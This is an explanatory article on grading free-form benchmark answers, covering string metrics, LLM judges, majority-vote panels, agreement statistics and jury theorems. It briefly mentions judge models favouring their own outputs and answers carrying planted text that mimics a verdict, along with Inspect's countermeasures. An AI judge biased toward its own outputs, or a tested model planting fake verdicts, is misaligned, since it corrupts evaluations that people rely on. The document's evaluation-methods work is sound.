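# Majority Voting by LLM Judges in Place of Exact String Matching for Free-Form Answers

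## How free-form answers are scored

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions used to compare language models. Some benchmarks are multiple choice, so a program only has to check which letter the model picked. Others ask for a free-form answer, which the model writes in its own words. Each of these questions comes with a reference answer, recorded as correct, and the model's answer has to be checked for whether it means the same thing. People do this well, but they are slow and expensive, so most benchmarks use an automatic rule. For years, that rule compared the two answers as strings. Many evaluators now have a language model judge the answer instead, and some use the majority vote of several models.

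### Comparing strings

The standard string metrics come from reading-comprehension datasets, in which a system answers questions about a passage. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, collected 107,785 question-answer pairs on 536 Wikipedia articles. Crowdworkers wrote the questions and highlighted the answers in the passage, so every reference answer is an excerpt from the passage, often no longer than a name or a date. Rajpurkar and colleagues noted that such answers are easier to evaluate than free-form ones, and they used exact match and token F1 to score them.

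Exact match gives an answer 1 if it is the same string as a reference after some simple clean-up, and 0 otherwise. The usual clean-up puts both strings in lower case and removes punctuation, surplus spaces and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Write $N(\cdot)$ for the clean-up, $a$ for the answer and $r$ for a reference:

$$\mathrm{EM}(a) = 1 \text{ if } N(a) = N(r) \text{ for at least one } r, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

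Containment match is looser:

$$\mathrm{CM}(a) = 1 \text{ if } N(r) \text{ appears anywhere inside } N(a) \text{ for at least one } r, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) uses this version because it works better on the long answers that language models write.

Token F1 gives partial credit. Let $|a|$ and $|r|$ be the number of words in the answer and the reference after clean-up, and let $s$ be the number of words they share, counting a repeated word as often as it occurs in both. Precision is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the answer. F1 is their harmonic mean:

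$$\text{precision} = \frac{s}{|a|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{s}{|r|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If no words overlap, F1 is 0. If a question has several references, the answer is scored against each one and keeps the highest F1. The benchmark score is the average over questions.

Word-overlap F1 ignores word order and meaning. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, show its limits with a question about who once ruled Silesia, where the reference is "Poland" and the answer given is "The early Polish state". After clean-up, the strings "early polish state" and "poland" share no word, so F1 is 0. Exact match and containment match also give 0, although the answer may well be correct.

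Now suppose the reference is "not approved in 2019" and a model answers "Approved in 2019". All three words of the answer occur in the reference, so precision is 3/3 = 1. Three of the reference's four words occur in the answer, so recall is 3/4 = 0.75. F1 is therefore 1.5/1.75, or 0.857, even though the answer says the opposite of the reference. Exact match and containment match correctly give 0. But if the reference is "approved in 2019" and the model answers "not approved in 2019", containment match accepts the wrong answer because it contains the reference.

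These flaws appeared even with short extracted answers. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one crowdworker's answers against those of the others, and human performance was only 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Most mismatches came from optional words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough", rather than real disagreement. In *Quasar* (2017), a dataset of questions that a system answers by searching and reading, human testers lost marks for entering "0" where the reference had "zero".

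*Quasar* defends the metrics on the grounds that comparisons between systems may still be meaningful. That holds if a metric errs about equally often on every system, but error rates sometimes differ. Verga and colleagues found that exact match gave lower scores to the Command models of their own company, Cohere, because the models tended to write in Canadian or British English, while the references typically put dates in the American order of month, day and year.

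Chat models made these problems worse because they tend to answer in sentences. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026), a system asked for the largest city in Ohio wrote "The largest city in Ohio is Columbus." Against a reference of "Columbus", that sentence would score 0 on exact match and 0.286 on token F1, since only one of the six words left after dropping "the" is in the reference. Containment match would accept it, but would still reject "the FBI" where the reference is "Federal Bureau of Investigation", an example from *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026). Numbers and units cause further difficulties. Benchmark creators can add more references, but they cannot foresee every wording, and exact match still rejects a large share of correct answers.

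### Judges, panels and votes

A judge is a language model that decides whether an answer is correct. It usually receives the question, the reference answer and the answer under review, along with grading instructions, and returns "correct" or "incorrect". Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, write the verdict as a function of those three inputs, which in the notation used above is $v = \mathrm{LLM}(q, r, a)$, with $q$ for the question. A recent example is *VisProve* (2026), a study of question answering over scientific documents. Its judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, sees the three texts and nothing else: no document pages and no name of the model under test. The instructions accept faithful paraphrases, equivalent units and harmless rounding, and they do not require any shared words. (This judge gives a score from 0 to 5; a yes-or-no verdict is more convenient for voting.)

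The judge's accuracy depends a good deal on whether it sees the reference. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares judges on the same 500 pairs by balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on good items and on bad items, so guessing scores 0.5. A judge with the reference scored 0.919, one with relevant background knowledge instead scored 0.852, and one with neither scored 0.645. Part of the reference's advantage arises because correct answers often just repeat it. The same study concludes that a reference makes judging worse when it is only one of many acceptable outputs, as with summaries, because the judge starts to flag correct sentences. The evidence for this is weaker, though, because the rise in false alarms was within noise under one of the two scoring methods.

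A panel is a group of different judges that score the same answer without seeing each other's verdicts. Verga and colleagues proposed panels because a single judge has biases, including a tendency to favour its own outputs. Their panel had three small models from different developers: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. These models are now dated, but the design is still used. Each judge $k$ returns a verdict $v_k$, and a voting function combines the verdicts into one.

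For yes-or-no verdicts the natural voting function is the majority vote: the answer counts as correct if more than half of the judges say so. With $K$ judges, and $v_k = 1$ for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", the condition is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k > \frac{K}{2}$$

*SciEGQA* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses five judges, so an answer needs three votes. An odd number of judges rules out ties as long as every judge votes. GPT-6.1 Terra, one of the models Feng and colleagues tried, declined to score between 8% and 13% of answers under ordinary judging prompts that allowed it to decline. Under the formula above, a missing vote counts as a vote against the answer unless the evaluators write a separate rule for it.

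### Agreement with the reference or with the facts

In reference-based grading, an answer is correct if it agrees with the recorded answer, while in fact-based grading, it is correct if it is true and answers the question. An answer can be correct under one definition and incorrect under the other when the reference is wrong, out of date or incomplete.

The Ohio question is a real case of this. The dataset's references are "Cleveland, Ohio" and variants of it, but Cleveland is no longer the state's largest city. Columbus is, yet the study's reference-based judge gave that answer 0 because it didn't match the references. To find out how common such cases are, Feng and colleagues had two annotators label 400 answers to general-knowledge questions. The annotators saw only the question and the answer, and looked up the facts themselves. By the study's weighted estimate, about 30% of the answers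 that the dataset's reference-based labels mark incorrect are factually correct, while only about 4% of those marked correct are factually wrong. The labels are therefore much more reliable when they mark an answer correct than when they mark it incorrect.

Their own grader, FactForm, builds on that asymmetry. It generally accepts an answer that matches the reference. If the answer doesn't match, FactForm checks it against a short note compiled from Wikipedia using only the question, so that the answer cannot influence the evidence. This recovers many wrongly rejected answers but also introduces new errors. For example, one question asks which number on the Beaufort scale equates to a gale. The reference is 8 and the model answered 9, but FactForm accepted the answer because the Wikipedia note loosely described a gale as spanning forces 8 and 9. On the answers that the dataset marks correct,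 a plain reference-based judge made fewer errors than FactForm. Checking facts may not be worth the extra step when the references are complete and current.

Judges also do not always grade by the reference they are given. Lee and colleagues replaced references with wrong ones and asked judges to follow them strictly. On a set of science questions, the accuracy of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the new reference was a random answer of the same type. It often rejected answers that matched the reference, apparently because the reference conflicted with its own knowledge. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, so this seems to be largely a weakness of older judges, though Lee and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion.

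Human graders need a standard too. Verga and colleagues asked their graders whether the answer contained the meaning of the reference, while Feng and colleagues asked theirs about the facts. The same verdicts from a judge could therefore agree closely with one group of graders and much less with the other.

### Measuring a grader's errors

Under either standard, a grader can mark a correct answer wrong (a false rejection) or a wrong answer correct (a false acceptance). Researchers usually count these errors by comparing the judge's verdicts with human verdicts, which they treat as the truth.

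*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, gives a typical breakdown of verdicts. The judge and the humans both marked 61.2% of the answers correct and 27.1% incorrect. The judge rejected another 10.8% that the humans accepted, and accepted 0.9% that the humans rejected. Percent agreement is the share of answers on which the two give the same verdict, here 61.2 + 27.1 = 88.3%. It does not show that false rejections were far more common than false acceptances. The false rejections are 10.8% of all answers but 15% of the correct ones, because the humans accepted only 72% of the total.

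Some agreement would occur even if both graders handed out verdicts at random, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = hj + (1-h)(1-j)$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, and $h$ and $j$ are the shares of answers that the human and the judge mark correct. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. Verga and colleagues treat values above 0.8 as strong and above 0.6 as moderate, though they acknowledge that opinions vary. For the legal answers, $p_e$ is 0.553 and kappa is 0.74.

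Kappa behaves oddly when nearly all the answers are correct. The table gives invented counts for two sets of 100 answers, and the judge and human disagree on six answers in each set.

| | Nearly all correct | Half correct |
|---|---|---|
| Both say correct | 93 | 47 |
| Both say wrong | 1 | 47 |
| Only the judge says correct | 3 | 3 |
| Only the human says correct | 3 | 3 |
| Percent agreement | 94% | 94% |
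| Agreement expected by chance | 92.3% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.22 | 0.88 |

In the left-hand column, each grader marks 96% of answers correct, so two graders choosing at random in those proportions would agree on 92.3% of the answers. The observed agreement of 94% is barely higher, so kappa is low. Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, it occurs when most cases truly belong to one category, and also when one rater strongly favours one category.

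The low kappa should be taken seriously, because the judge missed three of the four answers that the human marked wrong in the left-hand column. A program that always printed "correct" would agree with the human on 96% of the same answers, more than the judge did, but its kappa would be 0.

But part of the drop comes from the mix of answers alone. A judge that misjudges 6% of correct answers and 6% of wrong answers on every test has a kappa of 0.88 if half the answers are correct and about 0.53 if 96% are. The same judge would seem to get worse as the models under test got better. Saparina and Lapata met the paradox with human raters, when three annotators checked whether a model's stated reading of a question fitted its answer. All three agreed on 81% of the items in one dataset, yet Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's for more than two raters, was only 0.30, because over 90% of the judgments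 were positive. They also reported Gwet's AC1, a statistic less sensitive to such imbalance, which was 0.84. A simpler safeguard for judges is to report false rejections as a share of the correct answers and false acceptances as a share of the wrong ones, since neither rate changes merely because the mix of answers does.

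## A five-judge protocol, step by step

Yu and colleagues describe SciEGQA's judging panel in enough detail to trace an answer through to the benchmark score. SciEGQA has 1,623 questions about 80 scientific papers in eight fields, including physics, economics and quantitative biology. Specialists wrote the questions, each with a short reference answer. The models under test receive images of the whole paper, of only the pages that contain the evidence, or of just the relevant paragraphs, tables and figures. They must return a final answer without an explanation. In a separate test, a model only marks the relevant regions of a page, and Qwen3.5-27B answers from crops of those regions.

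### From five verdicts to one score

Each judge sees the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, but not the paper. Yu and colleagues instruct it to accept answers that mean the same as the reference, and to reject those that contradict it, leave out required information, add a substantive error or fail to answer the question. The judge must return a single word, "correct" or "incorrect". The instructions set no limit on rounding and do not mention units, so each judge must decide such cases itself.

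The five judges are DeepSeek-V4, Gemini-3, GPT-5, Claude-4.6 and Qwen3-235B-A22B, each from a different developer. All receive the same text and use the same generation settings. An answer scores 1 if at least three judges accept it and 0 otherwise, and the benchmark score is the average over all 1,623 questions.

In this invented example, the question is which two problems made a field instrument less accurate in cold weather. The reference is "sensor drift and condensation on the lens", and a model answers "Condensation on the lens and drifting sensor readings, mostly the former". Exact match and containment match both give 0, and token F1 is 0.667. Suppose DeepSeek-V4, Gemini-3 and Qwen3 vote "correct" because the answer names both problems, while GPT-5 and Claude-4.6 vote "incorrect" because nothing in the reference supports "mostly the former". The answer passes with three of the five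 votes. It adds as much to the benchmark score as an answer that all five judges accepted, but would have added nothing if one more judge had voted "incorrect". The disputed phrase may well be true, but only someone with the paper could check it.

Close votes can matter for rankings. With the cropped evidence in view, GPT-5.2 scored 85.15%, meaning 1,382 of its answers won three or more votes. A fine-tuned GLM-4.6V-Flash scored 85.10%. The gap is about one answer, so a single changed vote could close it.

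The panel also requires many verdicts. Evaluating each model takes 1,623 × 5 = 8,115 per test condition, and the main results cover 14 models under four conditions, for a total of roughly 450,000.

Nine of the 14 models being scored belong to the Qwen, GPT or Claude families, each of which also supplies a judge. In the test with self-marked regions, Qwen3.5-27B writes every answer, so one judge always comes from the same family as the model it scores. This is a concern because models may favour their own outputs. But that judge has only one vote in five, so its bias can change the result only when the other four judges split two against two.

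### The human check

To validate the panel, Yu and colleagues drew 200 answers at random and had people grade them independently. The human verdict matched the panel's majority on 184 answers, or 92.0%, and Cohen's kappa was 0.802.

With only 200 answers, chance could have moved that figure by a few points. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for a proportion $\hat p$ measured on $n$ items, with $z = 1.96$:

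$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}} = \frac{0.9296 \pm 0.0388}{1.0192}$$

The interval runs from 87.4% to 95.0%. It allows for the luck of the draw only, and not for mistakes by the annotators.

Yu and colleagues do not report the direction of the 16 disagreements, which matters more than the width of the interval. The kappa gives some idea of what is at stake. Rearranging its formula gives the agreement expected by chance:

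$$p_e = \frac{p_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa} = \frac{0.920 - 0.802}{0.198} \approx 0.60$$

The panel and the annotators would agree this often by chance if each marked about 72% of the answers correct. A share of 28% would also fit, but 72% is closer to what most models scored when given the right pages. If all 16 disagreements were false rejections, the panel would reject about one correct answer in ten, and its score for the sample would be 8 points too low. If all 16 were false acceptances, it would accept about one wrong answer in four, and the score would be 8 points too high. With eight of each, the errors would cancel out in the score.

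Yu and colleagues report agreement for the majority vote but not for each judge, so the best single judge may have done as well as the panel. They call exact string matching inadequate without reporting how it would have scored the same answers. They also don't break agreement down by type of answer, although a yes-or-no answer is much easier to grade than a list or a measurement. They don't say how many of the 200 answers came from each model. An even split would give about 14 per model, far too few to show whether the panel grades some models more harshly than others.

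A supplementary experiment with a single judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 300 of the questions suggests that the choice of grader could matter a lot. Qwen3.5-27B scored 90.3% with the cropped evidence, against 77.0% on the full benchmark with the five-judge panel. The smaller set has a larger share of questions that span several pages, which are generally harder, so its score should have been slightly lower if anything. A more lenient judge would explain the gap, but so would an easier sample of questions or some difference in settings. Running both graders on the same answers would show how much of the gap comes from the judge.

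### Which judges, and how many

The first step is to choose the judges. Ranking candidates by their accuracy against human graders can mislead when most answers are good, as percent agreement can. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a set of four factuality benchmarks from Google DeepMind. In one of them, FACTS Grounding, judges decide whether a document supports every claim in a long response. This task differs from matching an answer to a short reference, but the problem of choosing judges is the same.

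Cheng and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and instructions on 320 responses that people had rated. About 79% of the responses were fully supported, so a judge that accepted every response would have been about 79% accurate. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, 80.9%, but the published rates imply that it accepted 58 of the 68 unsupported responses. GPT-5 with revised instructions accepted only 22 of those 68, but it also rejected 69 of the 252 supported responses, so its accuracy was only 71.6%. Cheng and colleagues ranked the combinations by a measure that gives acceptances and rejections equal weight, and chose GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

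Judges can also be selected without human labels. *LISAA* (Cohen, Agmon and colleagues, 2024; since updated to include models from 2025) tests whether models give users safe advice about information security. Its authors searched all groups of three or more judges for the one whose members agreed most with each other, excluding groups that contained closely related models such as GPT-5.0 and GPT-5.1. The selected judges were GPT-5-mini, Grok-4-fast and Mistral-small-24b.

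The reasoning is that capable judges should converge on the true verdict. But judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes, and a search for maximum agreement would reward that just as much. Cohen and colleagues therefore checked the result against human scores for 90 responses, and all three judges were among the five models that correlated best with the human scores. Their correlations ranged from 0.87 to 0.91 with the human scores and from 0.91 to 0.96 with each other. Shared errors could explain the higher agreement between judges, but with so few responses the difference could also be noise.

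Panel size depends mostly on cost, which rises in proportion to the number of judges. Microsoft's *Grader*, a page of documentation for the testing tool Vally, suggests pairing one strong judge with one or two cheaper ones. An evaluator can also skip the panel for easy answers. UK AISI's *Multiple Scorers* describes a cascade for Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute, that tries exact match first and calls a judge only if the strings differ. This works because exact match rarely accepts a wrong answer, and the judge rechecks every answer that exact match rejects. In SciEGQA, a cascade would save five calls for each answer that repeats the reference word for word.

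### Ties and missing verdicts

A panel with an odd number of judges can still tie if a judge times out, declines to grade or writes something the software cannot read as a verdict. Yu and colleagues describe no rule for such cases, and the rules in evaluation tools vary.

In Inspect, according to UK AISI's *Model Grading*, a grade wins only if more than half of the full panel returns it. A judge without a readable grade casts no vote but still counts toward the panel's size. If no grade wins, the answer goes unscored and is left out of the average. Vally instead discards failed judges and takes a majority of the rest. If the vote is tied, it averages their scores and passes the answer if the average reaches a threshold (0.5 by default).

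The table applies these rules to two invented votes, using default settings and yes-or-no verdicts. The top row uses the plain majority formula and counts a missing verdict as 0.

| Rule | Four judges: 2 correct, 2 incorrect | Five judges: 2 correct, 1 incorrect, 2 missing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain majority formula | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Inspect | No grade | No grade |
| Vally | Correct | Correct |

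Depending on the protocol's rules, the same votes can count for a model, against it or not at all. Leaving answers unscored changes the denominator. If a panel accepts 70 answers out of 100, rejects 20 and leaves 10 unscored, accuracy is 70/90 = 77.8% when the unscored answers are excluded and 70% when they count as wrong. The higher figure is misleading if judges fail mostly on answers that are long, garbled or otherwise likely to be wrong. Reporting the number of unscored answers lets readers see the problem.

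Some evaluators let judges abstain. In FACTS Parametric, which tests factual recall with short questions, Cheng and colleagues added the label "unknown" for when the judge cannot tell whether the answer and the reference agree. They found this made the grading more accurate, though they give no figures.

Software can also misread a verdict, especially if the answer being graded contains text that looks like one. Inspect therefore takes the last grade in the judge's output, and marks the start and end of the answer with a random code that the tested model could not have known. Adding judges would not reliably replace these precautions, because every judge reads the same planted text.

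### Majority, unanimity or averaging

A majority vote treats false acceptances and false rejections alike. That suits a benchmark, where either error distorts the score, but it doesn't suit every use. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, study panels that decide whether to accept database queries written by a language model. They require every judge to say "correct", because a wrong query can silently corrupt an analysis, while a rejected one just goes to a human reviewer.

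Their test has an advantage over most studies of judges because the right verdict does not depend on anyone's opinion. They ran each query on ten databases and labelled it correct if it returned the same results as a human-written query on all ten. They then tested all 63 possible panels of one to six judges drawn from six open models. Small unanimous panels of strong models accepted fewer wrong queries while still passing many correct ones, but the result depended heavily on which models were on the panel.

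If acceptance requires a unanimous vote, adding a judge can turn an acceptance into a rejection but never the reverse. A single judge that rejects too many answers can therefore make the whole panel too strict. The invented SciEGQA answer would fail under this rule, as would any answer with a 4 to 1 vote.

In FACTS Grounding, Cheng and colleagues calculate the share of responses that each of the two judges accepts, then average the two shares. Both judges also screen out responses that dodge the user's request. Averaging avoids ties and gives some weight to a split vote, so the invented answer would earn 0.6 instead of 1. But one judge's errors still affect the score. If one judge in five scores a model 10 points too high, the average rises by 2 points even if the other four are always right. A majority vote would remove that error, because the four accurate judges would prevail on every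 answer.

### Several models or several calls to one

A cheaper way to get several votes is to ask one model the same question several times. *Towards Robust QA Evaluation via Open LLMs* (Kamalloo, Upadhyay and Lin, 2024) presents a tool that does this with small open models. The judge explains its reasoning before each verdict, and the tool takes the majority of three verdicts.

In one of their examples, the question is who lived in Jamestown before the English arrived. The reference is "Uninhabited" and the answer is "Virginia Algonquians". Two of the three responses accept the answer because the wider area was inhabited, while the third rejects it because it contradicts the reference. The tool accepts the answer by two votes to one. (Kamalloo and colleagues allow the judge to use its own knowledge, and they regard the reference as wrong.)

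One test of the method ranked 12 question-answering systems on 301 questions and compared the order with the one from human grading. The best small judge, Zephyr-7B, reached a rank correlation of 0.874 with one response, 0.930 with three and 0.938 with nine, where 1 would mean the same order. Most of the gain came from the first two extra responses. A single response from the much larger GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.970, so a better judge helped more than extra votes from a weak one.

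These models are now obsolete, and a correlation over 12 systems can shift noticeably if two of them swap ranks. The gain also depended on how the tool produced the responses. The figures above come from beam search, which keeps several of the most probable continuations. With random sampling, which is closer to calling a commercial model three times, three responses reached only 0.898.

Repeated calls can correct a judge's occasional errors, but not a misinterpretation it repeats every time. They also don't help if the judge's output never varies, though in practice it often does. UK AISI warns that grades for borderline answers can change from run to run under providers' usual settings. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero reduces this variation but doesn't always eliminate it. Some recent models, including GPT-6 Luna, do not accept that setting while reasoning.

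For FACTS Parametric, Cheng and colleagues graded each answer three times with Gemini 2.5 Pro, then tried one grade each from Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Grok 4. The ranking of the tested models stayed the same, so they kept Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only judge for simplicity. That is reasonable for a leaderboard of short, unambiguous answers, but a stable ranking doesn't prove that the scores were equally accurate. Apollo Research (2026) studied a different task, in which monitoring models score AI systems' behaviour, and found that averaging models from several providers consistently beat repeated runs of one model.

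### Current practice

Evaluation software makes panels easy to set up, but usually leaves the choice to the user. Inspect calls several judges only if the user lists them. If the user doesn't specify a grader, the model under test grades its own answers. Inspect's majority rule is fairly new. Earlier versions took the most frequent grade, even if fewer than half the judges gave it, and users can still select that rule. Results from different versions may therefore not be comparable. Vally averages scores unless the user asks for a majority. OpenAI's *Grader Models* describes a "multi-grader" that combines several graders through a formula, so users who want a majority vote have to write it as a formula. HELM, a widely used framework from Stanford, moved to maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

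Many benchmarks of 2025 and 2026 still rely on one judge. The questions in *CorpusQA* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) require a model to combine figures from hundreds of documents. Lu, Li and colleagues gave up string matching for the same reason as Yu and colleagues, but use a single judge, DeepSeek-V3, a model from 2024. The judge receives the question and two answers, with no indication of which is the reference, and explains its reasoning before deciding whether the answers are equivalent.

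Lu and colleagues did use a vote at an earlier stage, when they had three models extract the data behind the reference answers and kept only values with a clear majority. People then checked 2,000 of the extracted records. The paper reports no comparable check of the judge. The risk may be modest, because the tested models must answer with a number, a percentage, a short string or a list in a fixed format, which leaves less room for interpretation than SciEGQA's questions do.

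The table compares these benchmarks. FACTS Search tests answers that models find on the web, and FACTS Multimodal tests answers about images.

| Benchmark | Judges | Rule | Human check of the judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciEGQA | Five models | Majority | Panel's verdict on 200 answers |
| LISAA | Three models | Majority, on a three-point scale | Each judge on 90 responses |
| FACTS Grounding | Two models | Average | Each judge on 320 responses |
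| FACTS Parametric | One model, three calls | Average | None reported |
| FACTS Search | One model | Single verdict | None reported |
| FACTS Multimodal | One judge | Must cover the key facts and contradict none | Both verdicts, sample size not given |
| CorpusQA | One model | Single verdict | None reported |

These examples are too few to show which practice is more common, but relying on one judge carries a risk. *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (2026) compares Omni-Judge, which came with the original version of the benchmark, with GPT-5 mini on 4,181 mathematics problems. Switching judges changed the five tested models' accuracy scores and their ranking.

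A panel depends less on the quirks of any one judge, but the human checks in the table do not show how much more accurate it is than a single judge. Yu and colleagues checked only the combined verdict, while Cohen and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues checked only the individual judges. Measuring the benefit of voting requires checking both on the same answers.

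## What voting can and cannot correct in theory

A majority vote corrects a judge's mistake only if most of the panel judges that answer correctly. How often that happens depends on how accurate the judges are and whether they make mistakes on the same answers. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published the basic mathematics in a 1785 essay on majority decisions.

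### Condorcet's jury theorem

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, Condorcet's theorem applies when a group chooses between two options by majority vote. It assumes that the voters are competent and independent. In the simplest version, every voter has the same probability $p > 1/2$ of being right. Independence means that one judge's mistake on an answer does not change how likely another judge is to make a mistake on it.

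Under these assumptions, each pair of judges added to an odd-sized panel makes the majority more accurate, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. If $p$ is below one half, each added pair makes the majority less accurate, so a single judge is the most accurate choice.

For an odd number $K$ of judges, the probability that the majority is right is

$$P_K = \sum_{i=(K+1)/2}^{K} \binom{K}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{K-i}$$

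Each term is the probability that exactly $i$ judges are right. If three judges are each right 90% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.9³ = 0.729 and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243, so the majority is right 97.2% of the time. With five such judges, the majority is right 99.1% of the time, which reduces the error rate from 10% for a single judge to less than 1%.

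An accuracy of 90% is realistic for recent models. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models whether long research reports met specific requirements, and nine scored above 90% in balanced accuracy. No model reached 90% on the much longer records of coding agents at work. Majority voting improved the verdicts, with diminishing returns.

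But 90% is an average, and some answers are harder to judge than others. On answers where each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 31.7% of the time. Suppose such answers make up a tenth of a benchmark and each judge is right 95.6% of the time on the rest, so that each still averages 90%. Five judges reach 93.1% overall, but nine reach 92.7%. A very large panel would fall back to 90%, because it would get all the easy answers right and all the hard ones wrong.

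### Unequal skill

Suppose three independent judges have accuracies of 95%, 80% and 80%. The majority is right if all three are right (60.8%), if the strong judge and just one weak judge are right (30.4%), or if only the two weak judges are right (3.2%). The total is 94.4%, slightly below the strong judge alone, because the weak judges correct the strong one on 3.2% of answers but wrongly outvote it on 3.8%. A panel with two 80% judges and a stronger third judge beats the third judge alone only if that judge is less than about 94.1% accurate.

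An evaluator who knew these accuracies could give the judges unequal votes. If each judge is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers, the ideal weight for an independent judge is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 2.94 for the strong judge and 1.39 for each weak one. The two weak judges' weights add up to 2.77, so they could never outvote the strong judge, and the evaluator could drop them. In practice, finding the best judge requires human-labelled answers. Without them, a majority vote is a reasonable hedge, since its 94.4% accuracy is well above the 85% expected from picking one of the three judges at random.

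### Shared errors

Independence is the hardest assumption to defend for a panel of language models. The judges all read the same question, reference and answer, so an ambiguous phrase or a poor reference can mislead them all. They may also share misconceptions from similar training data.

Human juries have a version of this problem. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List argue that Condorcet's independence assumption holds only if the jurors' votes have no common cause more recent than the defendant's guilt or innocence. But jurors in a courtroom all rely on the same evidence, so adding jurors doesn't help if that evidence is misleading.

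Suppose that every judge misgrades the same 6% of answers and that the judges err independently on the rest. A panel's accuracy then cannot exceed 94%, however many judges vote. If each judge is 90% accurate overall, it is right on about 95.7% of the remaining answers. A majority of five is right on about 99.9% of those, so its overall accuracy is 0.94 × 0.999, or about 93.9%.

The table compares this case with the earlier examples. Every judge is 90% accurate overall in all three columns.

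| Judges | Equal difficulty, independent errors | One answer in ten is hard (40%) | 6% of answers fool every judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 93.0% | 93.5% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 92.7% | 94.0% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 90.0% | 94.0% |

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a jury theorem without assuming Condorcet's form of independence, and concluded that large groups are fallible but still better than small ones. The right-hand column follows that pattern but the middle column does not, so their premises must exclude a mixture like the one in the middle column. An evaluator who can't rule out such a mixture has no guarantee that a larger panel is better.

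### Random and systematic error

Voting cancels out much of the random error, which varies from judge to judge or between runs of the same judge. It doesn't correct systematic error, which leads most of the judges to make the same mistake on the same answer.

The difference is easiest to see when a panel averages its verdicts. Let $v$ be the variance of a typical judge's errors across answers, and let $c$ be the average covariance between two judges' errors, which measures how far they err together. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, give the variance of the average over $K$ judges as

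$$V_K = c + \frac{v - c}{K}$$

Adding judges shrinks the second term but does not change $c$. It also does not remove a constant bias, such as general leniency, which variance does not measure.

Voting can make a systematic error worse. AICET, a group at the National University of Singapore, tested 14 models as checkers of feedback and reported in *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* that they recognised valid feedback over 96% of the time but caught less than 25% of the invalid or hallucinated feedback. Suppose five judges had rates of exactly 96% and 25% and erred independently. Their majority would catch only about 10% of the invalid feedback, because at least three judges would have to reject it. Requiring unanimous acceptance would catch 76% of the invalid feedback but also reject 18% of the valid feedback.

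### The effective number of votes

Dividing $v$ by $V_K$ shows how many independent judges would reduce the variance as much as the panel does. This is the effective number of votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, computes it from the mean correlation $\bar\rho$ between pairs of judges' errors:

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\bar\rho}$$

The effective number of votes is $K$ when the judges' errors are uncorrelated ($\bar\rho = 0$) and 1 when they always err together ($\bar\rho = 1$). As $K$ grows, the effective number approaches a ceiling of $1/\bar\rho$. With a correlation of 0.2, five judges count as 2.8 votes and no panel can count as more than 5. With a correlation of 0.5, five judges count as 1.7 votes and the ceiling is 2. Kohli's nine judges counted as about two votes, as the paper's title indicates. The formula treats all pairs of judges as about equally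 correlated, so it can mislead if a panel contains two near-copies and several unrelated models.

In the example where every judge gets the same 6% of answers wrong, the error correlation is 0.57, so five judges are equivalent to only 1.5 independent ones. Their majority is still right 93.9% of the time, compared with 90% for one judge.

The effective number does not determine how accurate the majority will be, partly because it does not reflect how accurate each judge is. Five independent judges that are each right 60% of the time count as five votes, but their majority is right only 68.3% of the time, less often than a single judge that is right 90% of the time.

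Two panels of equally accurate judges can have the same effective number of votes but majority verdicts that differ greatly in accuracy. The two invented panels below each have three judges that are 90% accurate. Every pair of judges in a panel has an error correlation of 1/3, so each panel has an effective number of 1.8 votes. The counts are out of 100 answers.

| | All judges right | One wrong | Two wrong | All wrong | Majority accuracy |
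|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 78 | 18 | 0 | 4 | 96% |
| Panel B | 82 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 88% |

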